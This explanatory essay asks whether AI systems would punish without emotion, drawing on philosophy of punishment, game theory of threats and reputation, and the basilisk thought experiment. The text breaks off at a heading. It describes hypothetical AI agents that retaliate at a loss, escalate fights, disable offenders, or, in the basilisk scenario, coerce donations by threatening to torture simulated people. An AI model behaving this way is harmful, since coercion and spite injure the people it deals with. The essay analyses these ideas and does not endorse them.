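# Would advanced AI systems punish, and does punishment require emotion?

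## What punishment is and three ways it might depend on emotion

Punishment means making an agent worse off because of something it did or failed to do. Courts punish burglars, parents punish children, and shopkeepers punish customers who do not pay by refusing to serve them again. People usually feel some anger or indignation when they punish, which has led to disagreement about whether AI systems would do it. Some people expect an AI system without anger or jealousy would never punish anyone. Others reply that any far-sighted agent may adopt punishment as a strategy, or that AI systems trained on human behaviour will copy the human habit. The question matters for ordinary dealings between people and AI agents, and it also underlies the basilisk, a notorious thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it.

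Part of the disagreement is about words, so it helps to fix those first.

### Punishment and its neighbours

Suppose a seller ships goods to a buyer every month and the buyer pays on delivery. One month the buyer keeps the goods without paying. The seller, which could be a person, a firm or a program, stops dealing with the buyer. Whether this is punishment depends on why the seller stopped.

The definition above is close to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham's. *The Rationale of Punishment*, published under his name in 1830, defines punishment as an evil that comes to someone "from the direct intention of another", because of an act that appears to have been done or omitted. On this definition, the punisher must intend the burden, but the offence need only appear to have happened. A seller who cuts off an honest buyer because a bank lost the payment has therefore still punished the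 buyer. Some philosophers disagree about whether innocent people can be punished. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* contrasts Susan Dimock, who holds that a penal system can victimise the innocent but cannot punish them, with H. L. A. Hart, who accepted such cases as substandard cases of punishment.

Several things look like punishment from outside. If the seller recalls a second shipment already on the road because it expects no payment for that one either, it is defending itself. If it closes the buyer's credit account so that the buyer cannot cheat again, that is incapacitation. A rough test is whether the seller would be just as content if the measure did the buyer no harm, perhaps because the buyer had found a better supplier. A seller who wanted protection would still have it, but one who wanted to punish would have failed. *Legal Punishment*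 (2001, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that some theorists argue for a similar reason that incapacitation is not a truly punitive aim. Cutting off a cheat nearly always both protects the agent and harms the cheat, so the bare fact that an agent stopped cooperating is weak evidence of its motive.

A threat comes earlier. "Pay or I stop dealing with you" costs the buyer nothing as long as the buyer pays. It aims at deterrence, which is preventing an act by making others expect a penalty for it, and it works only if it is a credible threat, one that the other side has reason to believe the seller will carry out. Punishment is the carrying out. (An agent whose threats always worked would never have to punish anybody, though everyone around it would be living under the prospect.)

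Prices also differ from punishment. If the seller offers late payment for a five per cent surcharge and does not mind which option the buyer takes, the surcharge follows from what the buyer did, but the seller is not trying to burden anyone. The Stanford entry separates punishment from taxation on the same ground. The last case is indifferent harm, where the seller drops the buyer because a bigger customer has come along. The buyer may lose as much as in the other cases, but not because of the cheating.

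Philosophers of law mostly use a narrower definition. *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, by Brown Coverdale and Wringe, describes a widely accepted account on which punishment is hard treatment of an offender by an appropriate authority in response to wrongdoing. The seller has no authority over the buyer, so nothing it does could count as punishment on that account. The broader definition suits the present question better because the dispute over AI is largely about agents that hold no office.

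Cutting off the buyer is costly punishment if the seller also loses something by it, such as a good customer. If another seller, whom the buyer never cheated, hears what happened and also refuses to deal with the buyer, that is third-party punishment.

### Instrumental punishment, retributive preference and spite

The seller may punish the buyer to encourage payment next time or to deter other buyers from cheating, which is instrumental punishment. Or the seller may have a retributive preference, meaning that they want the buyer to suffer for cheating regardless of the consequences.

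The two motives often lead to the same act, but in unusual cases they lead to different ones. Suppose the buyer is closing down tomorrow, nobody else will ever hear what happened, and the buyer has paid in advance for one last order. Refusing the order and returning the money would lose the seller a sale and protect it from nothing. A purely instrumental punisher would therefore fill the order, while a seller with a strong enough retributive preference would refuse it.

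Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who study conflict between AI systems, define spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. They list a general wish to frustrate others, a wish to harm members of a particular group, and vengefulness towards those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm. Retributive preference is therefore one form of spite in this technical sense. Many defenders of retribution would dislike this classification. In the popular view that *The Retributive Sentiments* (2020) describes, justice requires the culpable to suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing, which also limits how much they should suffer.

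The distinction has practical consequences. When a conflict destroys resources on both sides, an agent with spiteful preferences counts part of the other side's loss as a gain. As Macé and colleagues point out, this makes fighting seem less bad to the agent and winning more attractive, so it has less reason to settle. But they also want AI systems to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and they concede that telling a spiteful agent from one that punishes sensibly would need clearer concepts and better tests than they had.

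### What anger, envy and jealousy would each explain

An emotion can be seen as combining an appraisal (a reading of the situation), a feeling, and a tendency to act. In anger, the appraisal is that someone has wronged me or mine. P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives the example of someone treading on his hand. The pain may be the same whether the other person was trying to help him or acting from contempt, but only the contempt provokes real resentment. People get angry at the ill will they see in the act. They then tend to hit back, and ancient writers made this tendency part of the definition of anger. The Roman philosopher Seneca, in *On Anger*, treats anger as a desire to inflict punishment and reports that Aristotle called it a desire to repay suffering.

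Resentment, or anger on one's own behalf, would explain why the cheated seller punishes the buyer. It does not so easily explain why the second seller, who lost nothing, would do the same, but indignation might. Burms, Cuypers and De Mesel (2024), in *P.F. Strawson on Punishment and the Hypothesis of Symbolic Retribution*, distinguish the two by the demand that was breached. Resentment responds to a breach of "don't do that to me", while indignation responds to a breach of a rule about how anyone may treat others.

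Envy is a poor motive for punishment in the strict sense, because its target need not have done anything. An envious person sees that someone else has a good they lack, and tends to want to catch up or pull the other person down. A seller who wants to ruin a competitor for prospering is being spiteful, but is punishing only if the seller treats the prosperity itself as an offence. Seneca mentions envy only as a comparison. He argues that if a good man had to be angry at crimes, he would also have to envy the wicked their riches, and that a good judge does neither.

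Jealousy comes closer to punishment. It concerns the possible loss of a relationship or position to a rival, so its target can be either the other party to the relationship or the rival. A jealous seller might raise its prices for a buyer who starts ordering elsewhere. It is doubtful that the buyer did anything wrong, but the seller is responding to something the buyer did, which is enough to count as punishment. Harm to the rival seller is harder to classify, since the rival may have done nothing except compete.

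So when people infer from "no anger or jealousy" to "no punishment", anger and its relative indignation carry most of the weight. There remains the matter of the feeling. The second book of Seneca's essay, which also circulates as *Of Anger*, has the brave man turning pale as he arms for battle, and treats such stirrings as mere impulses of the body. Anger, for Seneca, needs the consent of the mind to a thought of injury and revenge. That puts the weight on judgement and impulse and takes it off the racing heart. An artificial system might have an internal state that registers a wrong and pushes towards retaliation while nothing is felt at all. The term for this is an emotion-like state: one that plays the part of an emotion in guiding behaviour, whether or not there is any experience behind it. (Seneca himself would have been surprised at the application. He thought that only human beings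 could be angry, because only they could reason.)

### Three claims in "punishment requires emotion"

People who say that punishment requires emotion may be making any of three claims, and evidence about one can be irrelevant to another.

**The conceptual claim** is that a burden is not punishment unless it expresses condemnation or resentment. Its best-known source is the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1965 article on the expressive function of punishment. *Punishment as Language* quotes him calling punishment a "conventional device" for expressing resentment, indignation and disapproval. On this view, a parking ticket is only a penalty because it expresses none of these. Likewise, the seller who stops dealing with a cheating buyer as a matter of policy, without reproach, has penalised the buyer but not punished them.

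The line is not very sharp. Class notes from Pomona College give the example of the fine for parking in a space for disabled drivers, an offense people resent a good deal. The notes also record a student's objection that prison seems unnecessary if the point is to express condemnation, since some other way of expressing it would do. Feinberg's wording also matters for machines, because it says the attitudes may belong either to the punishing authority or to those in whose name it punishes. A judge who feels nothing still expresses the community's indignation, and it is not obvious why an unfeeling program that enforced a community's rules could not do the same.

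Strawson contrasts what he calls reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, with an objective attitude, in which one sees another person as something to manage, treat, cure or train. We take the objective attitude towards small children or people acting under a compulsion. Strawson objects that philosophers who defend punishment purely as a means of regulating behaviour take this attitude towards everyone. He grants that punishment is useful, but he thinks they leave out that "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them."

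Strawson's account demands less emotion than one might suppose. He denies that "indignant boilings" always or even commonly accompany punishment, but he does require a readiness to acquiesce in the offender's suffering, as part of a whole range of moral attitudes. Commentators disagree about how to read him. Gary Watson suspected that the passage ties holding people responsible to retributive feeling, and suggested that the two could be separated. Burms and colleagues think that Strawson was a retributivist of some kind, but agree with those who say that indignation need not be vindictive and that the acquiescence may be very reluctant. McGeer (2014) reads him as a consequentialist, someone who justifies practices by their results.

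Seneca takes the opposite view. He thinks correction is sometimes necessary but should come "with discretion, not with anger". He compares the magistrate to a physician, who starts with diet and resorts to surgery only if he must. The magistrate likewise moves from reprimand to disgrace, exile, prison and death, without hating anyone. To the objection that one cannot punish without anger, Seneca answers that legal punishment falls on strangers, so it can hardly come from anger. As an example of an angry judge, he describes Gnaeus Piso, who condemned a soldier for returning from leave without his comrade, assuming the soldier had murdered him. The comrade turned up just before the execution, and a centurion stopped it. Piso then had both soldiers killed, and also the centurion for stopping the execution.

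A calm punisher can still be harsh. In *On Anger*, Seneca says that a person guided by reason can calmly destroy whole families of enemies of the state, including wives and children. He counts it an advantage that reason holds to its purpose when anger would have cooled. Calm punishment also isn't always meant to achieve some further end. Seneca endorses Plato's remark that no wise man punishes because of a past wrong, only to prevent future ones, but he also says that a good man whose father has been killed will avenge him out of duty, without anger. Whether punishers feel anger is a separate question from why they punish, since someone in a rage can also punish to deter.

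Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* reaches a similar conclusion more directly. It holds that any principle that departs from utility is wrong for that reason alone, and that all punishment is in itself an evil, admissible only where it promises to prevent a greater one. On this view, indignation does not by itself justify any penalty. At most, it counts as one factor in calculating utility, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, satisfying people who want to see wrongdoers suffer might prevent private revenge.

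The conceptual claim seems to me to help very little in predicting what AI systems will do. A buyer cut off by a supplier loses the same trade whether the cutoff is called a punishment or a penalty. The distinction may still affect how people respond. Strawson observes that offenders who share the moral attitudes can accept a punishment as their due, without the resentment that an injury would normally cause. People might not respond that way to a penalty from something that plainly condemns nothing.

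**The causal claim** is that emotion produces punishment in humans. Experiments can test this claim, and it is independent of the conceptual claim. Seneca describes punishments driven by anger, such as those Piso ordered, yet he denies that punishment requires anger. Even if the causal claim were proven, it would explain only how humans come to punish. Concluding that an AI without emotion will not punish also requires assuming that nothing else could lead it to do so.

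**The functional claim** is that punishment requires something that fills the role emotion fills. The cheated seller's anger singles out the buyer as the culprit and makes a response urgent. It can also keep the seller willing to punish even when the seller would lose less by letting the matter drop. In this way anger may serve as a commitment device, meaning anything that binds an agent to a later act it would otherwise have no reason to perform. A written rule or a contract might also serve as one. If the functional claim is right, we should ask whether an AI system has anything that fills this role, and finding that it feels nothing would not answer that question.

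### Three predictions about AI

The prediction that AI will not punish draws on the view that hostile motives are products of human evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) states this view most clearly in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goals themselves come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Stories of robots that depose their masters, he writes, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributes the urges of human despots and killers to circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate, a history that an engineered system does not share. The introduction to his later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, repeats the passage. Pinker is writing about domination and mass killing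 and does not discuss punishment, but it is natural enough to extend his argument to it. If anger at cheats is also inherited from ancestors who had to live with cheats, an AI would lack it unless someone put it in.

A second camp expects any capable planner to punish when doing so advances its goals, and not otherwise. The planner needs a goal, an expectation of further dealings and some way to make the other party worse off, but it doesn't need a hostile motive. Macé and colleagues find it fairly clear, in theory, why you would punish those who harm you and whom you expect to meet again. Pinker's definition of intelligence leaves room for this view, because punishment is one of the means that a clever agent might find. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* similarly complained that he passes over instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals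 give an agent reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and influence.

The remaining prediction is that AI systems will acquire punitive habits from us, or from the way we train them. Macé and colleagues suggest that a system that learns by imitating people who retaliate even when it leaves them worse off might acquire a spiteful objective, and that some kinds of competitive training might have the same effect. They do not claim to know how likely either is. This is consistent with Pinker's account of where the motives first came from, but it adds a second way for a machine to get them.

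The predictions differ in how an AI seller treats the buyer who is closing down and a cheat who means to stay in business. If the seller lacks hostile motives and so never punishes, it will fill the first buyer's prepaid last order, and it will keep serving the second as long as it can protect itself from further loss. A planner also fills the last order, but it penalises the continuing customer for cheating if doing so improves later behaviour enough. A system that has picked up human vengefulness may refuse to serve either buyer.

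## When punishing pays for an agent without feelings

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. The agents in its models have goals and beliefs but no emotions, so the models are useful for studying punishment without emotion. Such agents often have reason to punish, but their reasons depend heavily on the future, and in some situations an angry agent can make credible threats that a calm agent can't.

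### Threats in a relationship with no known end

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a seller and a buyer trade by post, each sending their half of the deal before seeing the other's. Each can cooperate by sending what they promised or defect by sending rubbish. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3 (R, for reward). If both defect, each gets 1 (P, for punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, for temptation) and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. In a single round, two self-interested traders both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

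Repetition can change this. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It reflects both the agent's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects forever.

Against such a player, permanent cooperation is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). Defecting brings T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

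R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, an honest trader can expect to earn 30 in total, compared with 14 for a cheat. At δ = 0.3, the cheat does better, earning about 5.4 compared with the honest trader's 4.3.

The punisher also loses, getting 1 per round instead of the 3 that cooperation gave. But the punishment can continue without anger, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best reply for both.

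Rules milder than grim trigger can also work. Suppose that after a defection both players defect for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to cooperating. The defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each penalty round, so the penalty deters defection if δ + δ² + …, summed over the penalty rounds, is at least 1. Under tit-for-tat, another mild rule, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

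| Response to a defection | Smallest δ at which it deters | What follows one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|
| Defect for ever (grim trigger) | 0.50 | Cooperation never returns |
| Both defect for three rounds, then cooperate | 0.54 | Cooperation returns after three rounds |
| Both defect for two rounds, then cooperate | 0.62 | Cooperation returns after two rounds |
| Both defect for one round, then cooperate | None below 1 | Cooperation returns after one round |
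| Copy the other's last move (tit-for-tat) | 0.67 | Two such players take turns defecting until another accident |

Patient agents can therefore afford to be forgiving, and impatient ones need the threat of a long penalty.

Tit-for-tat has a less obvious weakness. Suppose both players use it, δ is 0.9, and one of them defects by accident. If the other retaliates, as the rule requires, the two fall into alternating defections, and the retaliator receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26. If the same player overlooked the accident, they would get 3 in every round, worth 30. With these payoffs, retaliating is the worse choice whenever δ is above two-thirds, the same range in which the threat of retaliation deters. A planner that recalculated at each step would therefore announce tit-for-tat but not retaliate after a defection.

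None of this shows that unemotional agents must punish. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, some with punishment and some without, and the mathematics does not determine which one the players will reach.

### A single decision to punish

The choice is easier to see from the position of one agent that has just suffered an offence. Punishing costs it c, once. If it does nothing, it will go on losing L in every later round. Punishing has a probability d of stopping those losses. The losses at stake are worth L(δ + δ² + …), or Lδ/(1−δ), so punishing pays if

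c < dLδ/(1−δ).

Suppose punishing lowers the agent's payoff by 2, the recurring loss is 1, and the chance of success is one half. At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the agent should punish. At δ = 0.5, with the same offence and penalty, it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent should not punish.

The inequality doesn't include the size of the past offence. An agent that followed it would ignore an enormous theft by someone who could never steal again, and might harshly punish a petty cheat who would otherwise cheat every week. Most people would find at least the first of these odd.

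Whether punishing pays also depends on d, which the agent has to estimate. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) argued that players should approach many games this way, by assigning subjective probabilities to the other side's later choices and working backwards from the end. For the patient agent above, punishing stops being worthwhile once d falls below 2/9, or about 22%. An agent will therefore punish less if it thinks its opponents are hard to discourage.

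### Why a known last round undoes the threat

In the cases so far, no one knew which round would be the last. *The chain store paradox* (Selten 1978) shows how much this matters. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor opens, the store can share the market or start a price war. The price war counts as punishment in the broad sense, although opening a shop is only unwelcome to the store, not wrong.

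The following payoffs fit a later version of the model. If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the store gets 2. If it enters and the store shares, the competitor gets 0.5 and the store gets 0. If it enters and the store fights, the competitor loses 0.5 and the store loses 1.

With only one town, the store would like to announce that it will fight if the competitor enters. If the competitor believes this and stays out, the store never has to fight, and neither side could do better by changing its plan alone. But if the competitor enters anyway, the store would lose 1 by fighting and nothing by sharing, so it shares. The threat therefore fails subgame perfection, a test for ruling out such bluffs that Selten proposed in 1965, according to the economics site Econlib. Under this test, a strategy must be the best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players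 never expect to reach.

The store still never fights when there are twenty towns, even though a price war in the first might seem likely to frighten off the other nineteen competitors. In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town cannot affect what happens in the twentieth, and the store will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor enters. It also applies to a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, so grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation there.

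In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten did not expect well-informed players to behave like this, which is why he called it a paradox. He thought that explaining what people do would take a theory of limited rationality. The argument is strange even on its own terms. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the store had for some reason fought every competitor so far, the next one would still be certain that the store would not fight it.

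### Reputation and a small doubt

Selten's argument depends on that certainty. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept his game but added a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. Its costs might be unusually low, or its owner might enjoy being tough. The store knows its type, but the competitors see only its actions.

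A strong store always fights, so a store that shares even once reveals that it is weak, and every later competitor will enter. A weak store therefore has a reason to fight too, since it loses 1 today but keeps deterring competitors in all the remaining towns. Competitors know that either type would fight early on, so they stay out.

With the payoffs above, a competitor stays out if it thinks the probability that the store is strong is greater than 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left. Since 0.5¹⁰ is 1/1,024, competitors who see a 1-in-1,000 chance that the store is strong will stay out as long as more than ten towns are left.

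If competitors start out thinking there is a one in ten chance that the store is strong, they stay out until three towns remain. The next competitor then enters, and a weak store fights it with probability one-third. If the store fights, competitors raise their estimate that it is strong to one in four. In the last town, a weak store always shares the market.

Kreps and Wilson also consider a store that discounts the future. If a weak store earns a in a town that nobody enters, and its discount factor δ is below 1/(a+1), it gives in to the first competitor. This is the same rule as for a single decision, with a cost of 1, a recurring loss of a, and certain success.

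In Milgrom and Roberts's own model, an ordinary store always loses money by fighting, but its competitors suspect that it might be following a simple rule, such as repeating whatever it did before. A reputation for fighting is worth more, and justifies more expensive fights, when the store expects to stay in the market longer and gives more weight to future profits. As the competitors' suspicion approaches zero, so does the chance of an actual fight, but the chance that the threat deters entry does not. An outsider might therefore see no punishment for years and wrongly conclude that the store would not fight.

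Every competitor may know that the store loses by fighting. But if they are unsure whether the others know it too, the store can still have reason to maintain a reputation for fighting.

A company that runs the same AI system in a million separate dealings is like a chain store with branches in a million towns, so a single reputation may be worth a great deal to it. The chain-store model also depends on others being unsure whether the punisher is vengeful, and people may be unsure of this about a machine. Their fear could give an indifferent machine a reason to act as if it were vengeful.

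The models do not determine which reputation an agent will want. An agent might do better by seeming reliable or generous. Kreps and Wilson suspected, without proof, that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of a long game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough. They thought game theory offered no help in making that choice.

### What anger would add

Punishing to build a reputation pays only if there are future dealings, but the economist Thomas Schelling saw that a hot temper might work without them. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, illustrate his idea with a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer and storms out. If the rage is real, the seller may refuse a deal that would have left both sides better off. A buyer who expects this has reason to offer more at the start. Schelling argued more generally that people can improve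 their bargaining position by limiting their own freedom, like a commander who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy knows it won't retreat.

Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* that emotions can guarantee that people carry out their threats and promises. The economist Robert Frank went further in *Passions Within Reason*, arguing that natural selection shaped love, sympathy, jealousy and rage as commitment devices.

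The chain store with a single town shows how such a device could be profitable. If a competitor enters, fighting costs the store 1 and sharing costs nothing, so a calm store shares. Suppose the owner has a temper, and hitting back brings satisfaction worth 2. Fighting is then worth +1 to the owner, so the threat is credible and the competitor stays out. The store earns 2 where a calm store would have earned nothing, and the owner never has to lose money by fighting. The New York Review of Books found it paradoxical that, in Frank's theory, people seem to do better for themselves by not always looking after themselves. Prospect resolved the paradox by separating immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. A person can gain from being known as someone who would act in anger, even though the act itself would be a loss.

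This angry owner is what Kreps and Wilson call a strong store. In a long game, a calm agent can pass for an angry one, so game theory separates anger from calculation less sharply than people tend to suppose. The difference has to show only in the last round, or in a one-time dealing that nobody else hears about.

Anger can guarantee a threat only if the other side can detect it in time and it is hard to switch off. It would be useless as a guarantee if it vanished as soon as the angry person worked out how much revenge would harm them. Reed and DeScioli note that emotions can override conscious beliefs. For example, people feel disgust at a dead cockroach even when they know it is sterile. Yet they also describe emotions as algorithms that weigh downsides against benefits, so that a starving hunter is less afraid of dangerous prey. If anger likewise cools as revenge becomes more harmful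 to the person taking it, it can guarantee only threats that would not harm that person too much to carry out.

*Credible Threats* (2025) builds emotions into a formal model and finds that spoken threats can have dramatic effects in settings where standard analysis predicts none. Experiments would have to test whether human anger works this way. But the argument requires only an agent that will carry out a threat at a loss and another agent that knows this.

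### Substitutes in software

A program might meet those requirements more easily than a person does, because it can show its rules to others. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the basic idea in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the modern definition, in which two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

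Go back to the prisoner's dilemma, played just once. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both players get 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1. This works as a penalty for choosing the wrong program, and it arrives in the only round there is. No future, reputation or anger comes into it. (Matching text is a fragile test, since a stray space would set off the penalty.)

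Program equilibrium also allows the threat that Selten's test ruled out. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that if each player in an ordinary game has chosen a definite action and neither could gain by changing it alone, programs that always take those actions are in program equilibrium too. "Fight any entrant" and "stay out" are such a pair in a single town. The threat failed Selten's test because the store would reconsider once the competitor had entered, but a store can't reconsider if it has handed the decision to a program it cannot recall. "Share" and "enter" are also such a pair, so readable code makes the threat possible but not inevitable. Presumably the side that commits first has the advantage.

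Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply the same idea to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code. Some agents of this kind can give others a reason to cooperate, and to be readable, without becoming exploitable themselves. But they warn that the results of even single games are counterintuitive and poorly understood. For example, a program's apparent friendliness can be misleading. With enough room to search for proofs, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against a copy of itself, while one that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate ends up cooperating with its copy.

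Those results assume that each side can see exactly how the other operates. This is hard with current AI systems because the numbers inside a neural network don't readily show how it would respond to provocation. A rival would also need to know that the system it inspected is the one actually running and that its owner can't replace it later.

A simpler substitute is to take the decision away from the injured party. A buyer can leave a deposit with a third party whose software pays it to the seller if the buyer defaults, so the seller doesn't need courage or a bad temper. Reed and DeScioli mention a related device, in which a merchant wins a lender's trust by signing a contract that makes failure to repay legally punishable. A company could also instruct its AI agent to pursue every unpaid bill, whatever the cost, and advertise that it has done so. This would serve the purpose Frank assigns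 to anger. But the agent would then cause harm at a loss, which makes it uncomfortably similar to the spiteful agents that worry Macé and colleagues, even if it follows a rule and has no desire to make anyone suffer.

The weakest device, and probably the most common, is a public record. In Kreps and Wilson's model, reputation works only because later competitors can see what happened to earlier ones. Suppose twenty other buyers will read about how the seller treats the buyer who is closing down tomorrow. Each would otherwise cost the seller 1 in the next round, and a penalty has a 15% chance of deterring each of them. The penalty then prevents an expected loss of 3, or 2.7 after discounting at δ = 0.9. If punishing costs 2, the seller should do it, even though the offender will never trade again. Records are less useful when cheats can easily change their names, as software agents often can.

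### Where the argument weakens

Mistakes are the most ordinary problem. If two players use grim trigger and there is a 1% chance in each round that one of them misreads the other's move as a defection, cooperation has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. The risk of a mistake also affects whether a single punishment is worthwhile. The patient agent in the earlier example loses 2 units by punishing and expects to gain 4.5. If punishing an innocent party brings no benefit, the agent must be at least 44% sure that it has the right culprit. If an innocent party would also hit back and do 5 units of damage, the agent must be about 74% sure. A careful agent would investigate first, and in doubtful cases it would prefer small penalties that it could reverse.

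The players may also renegotiate after a defection. Two grim-trigger players at δ = 0.9 then face a future worth 10 each, while renewed cooperation would be worth 30 each. The offender can propose that they forget the defection and cooperate again, and a calm victim should agree. If everyone can foresee this, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. An angry victim might refuse, which is another way anger could be useful.

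Another remedy that needs no anger is to make the penalty profitable for the victim. Suppose the offender has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to normal. The victim gets 5 in that round, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving at once, so it has no reason to let the offender off. The offender gets 0 and then cooperation from then on, worth 27 in total, which is better than refusing and facing the same demand again. Cheating followed by this penalty is worth 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, just short of the 30 from staying honest, so the penalty still deters. Calm agents therefore have good reason to prefer fines and compensation to penalties that hurt both sides.

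Escalation is a more serious danger. Kreps and Wilson also studied a store and a single competitor who meet repeatedly, each suspecting that the other might be the type that never backs down. Both therefore have a reputation to protect. In each round, a weak player gives in with a small probability and otherwise keeps fighting, hoping the other will give in first. If neither player is weak, the fight continues because neither gives in. Once the two have settled into the fight, its expected value to a weak player is zero, because the expected losses from fighting cancel the expected gains from winning.

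The fight depends on both sides having a long-term stake. When each competitor plays only once, a weak one nearly always stays out. Two automated systems that both serve many customers would be closer to the dangerous case, where both have a long-term stake. Two programs that had each irrevocably committed to fight would be in a worse position, because neither could back down even once it was clear what kind of opponent it faced.

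Finally, a sufficiently powerful agent may have no use for punishment. Punishment works by changing what someone chooses to do, and it may fail. In the example with δ = 0.9, punishing at a cost of 2 brings an expected net gain of 2.5. Locking the offender out, if certain to work, would save the full 9, so it would be the better choice at any cost below 6.5. An agent that could block a payment, revoke access or rewrite the offending program would often do that instead. This would not necessarily be merciful, since the offender might prefer a fine to permanent exclusion, let alone to being disabled. Deterrence becomes more attractive when there are many possible offenders and blocking each one has a separate cost.

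### When theory predicts punishment without emotion

An agent without feelings has reason to punish if it expects to deal again with the offender, or with others who will hear about the punishment, and if it values those future dealings enough to accept a loss now. Those it is trying to influence must be able to notice the penalty and change their behaviour. The agent must also be reasonably sure that it has found the culprit, and have no way to protect itself at a smaller loss.

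That describes much of ordinary commerce and would describe many AI agents working in it. In such settings, it seems wrong to predict that an AI without anger would never punish, unless its designers give it goals or rules that exclude punishing. The designers may well do so, since the agent's willingness to accept a loss to deter others comes from its goals.

An agent without feelings can be expected to let an offence go, however bad it was, if it cannot recur and nobody else will learn about it, unless the agent committed itself beforehand to punishing it. Such a commitment is worth making only if the other side can know of it before acting, and keeping it may mean punishing an act that nothing can now change.

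## The basilisk scenario

The basilisk is an extreme case of punishing an act that can no longer be changed, because the offence took place before the punisher existed. A user called Roko proposed the scenario in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts you in danger. Most people who discussed it at the time rejected it for good reasons, but several of those reasons assume that the AI doesn't want to hurt anyone as an end in itself.

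### Roko's argument

Roko's post is no longer on the site, but RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, reproduces its main paragraph in the article *Roko's basilisk*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People may one day build an AI that is benevolent and far more capable than they are. Roko had in mind one that would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a complete and consistent account of what people value.
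2. A benevolent AI would want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it might have saved many of them.
3. Some people alive today could bring it about sooner, mainly by giving money, and they can foresee how it would behave.
4. If they foresee that it will punish those who knew what was at stake and held back, some of them will give more.
5. The AI might therefore have precommitted to punishing people who knew and did not do all they could.

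An AI that doesn't exist yet can't promise anything, so "precommitted" can only mean that the AI, once built, follows this policy, and that people could have worked out beforehand that it would.

In Roko's version, the AI would punish potential donors who knew about existential risks (roughly, threats to humanity's survival) and gave less than all their disposable income to reduce them. People who had never thought about the matter would live happily, whereas in retellings the AI often tortures everyone who didn't help. Roko suggested that the victims might be the least generous half of those already working to reduce such risks. If they had died before the AI existed, it could simulate them and punish the simulations. Roko agreed that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". The punishment would also be a strange way to recruit donors,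 since someone who gave 40% of their income would end up worse off than someone who had never heard of the cause.

Rob Bensinger's 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* points out that Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI, not trying to raise money. When a commenter said that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He did suggest that worried donors could escape the threat by firmly resolving to donate any lottery winnings and then buying a ticket. Under one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of the draw happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of the donor would win and donate the money.

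The punishment in the basilisk scenario is purely instrumental, even though it looks like revenge, so the AI doesn't need to feel anger. The objection that a machine has no emotions therefore doesn't refute the argument. If it fails, it must be because the incentive doesn't work or because the AI would not be willing to use it.

### The deletion and the ban

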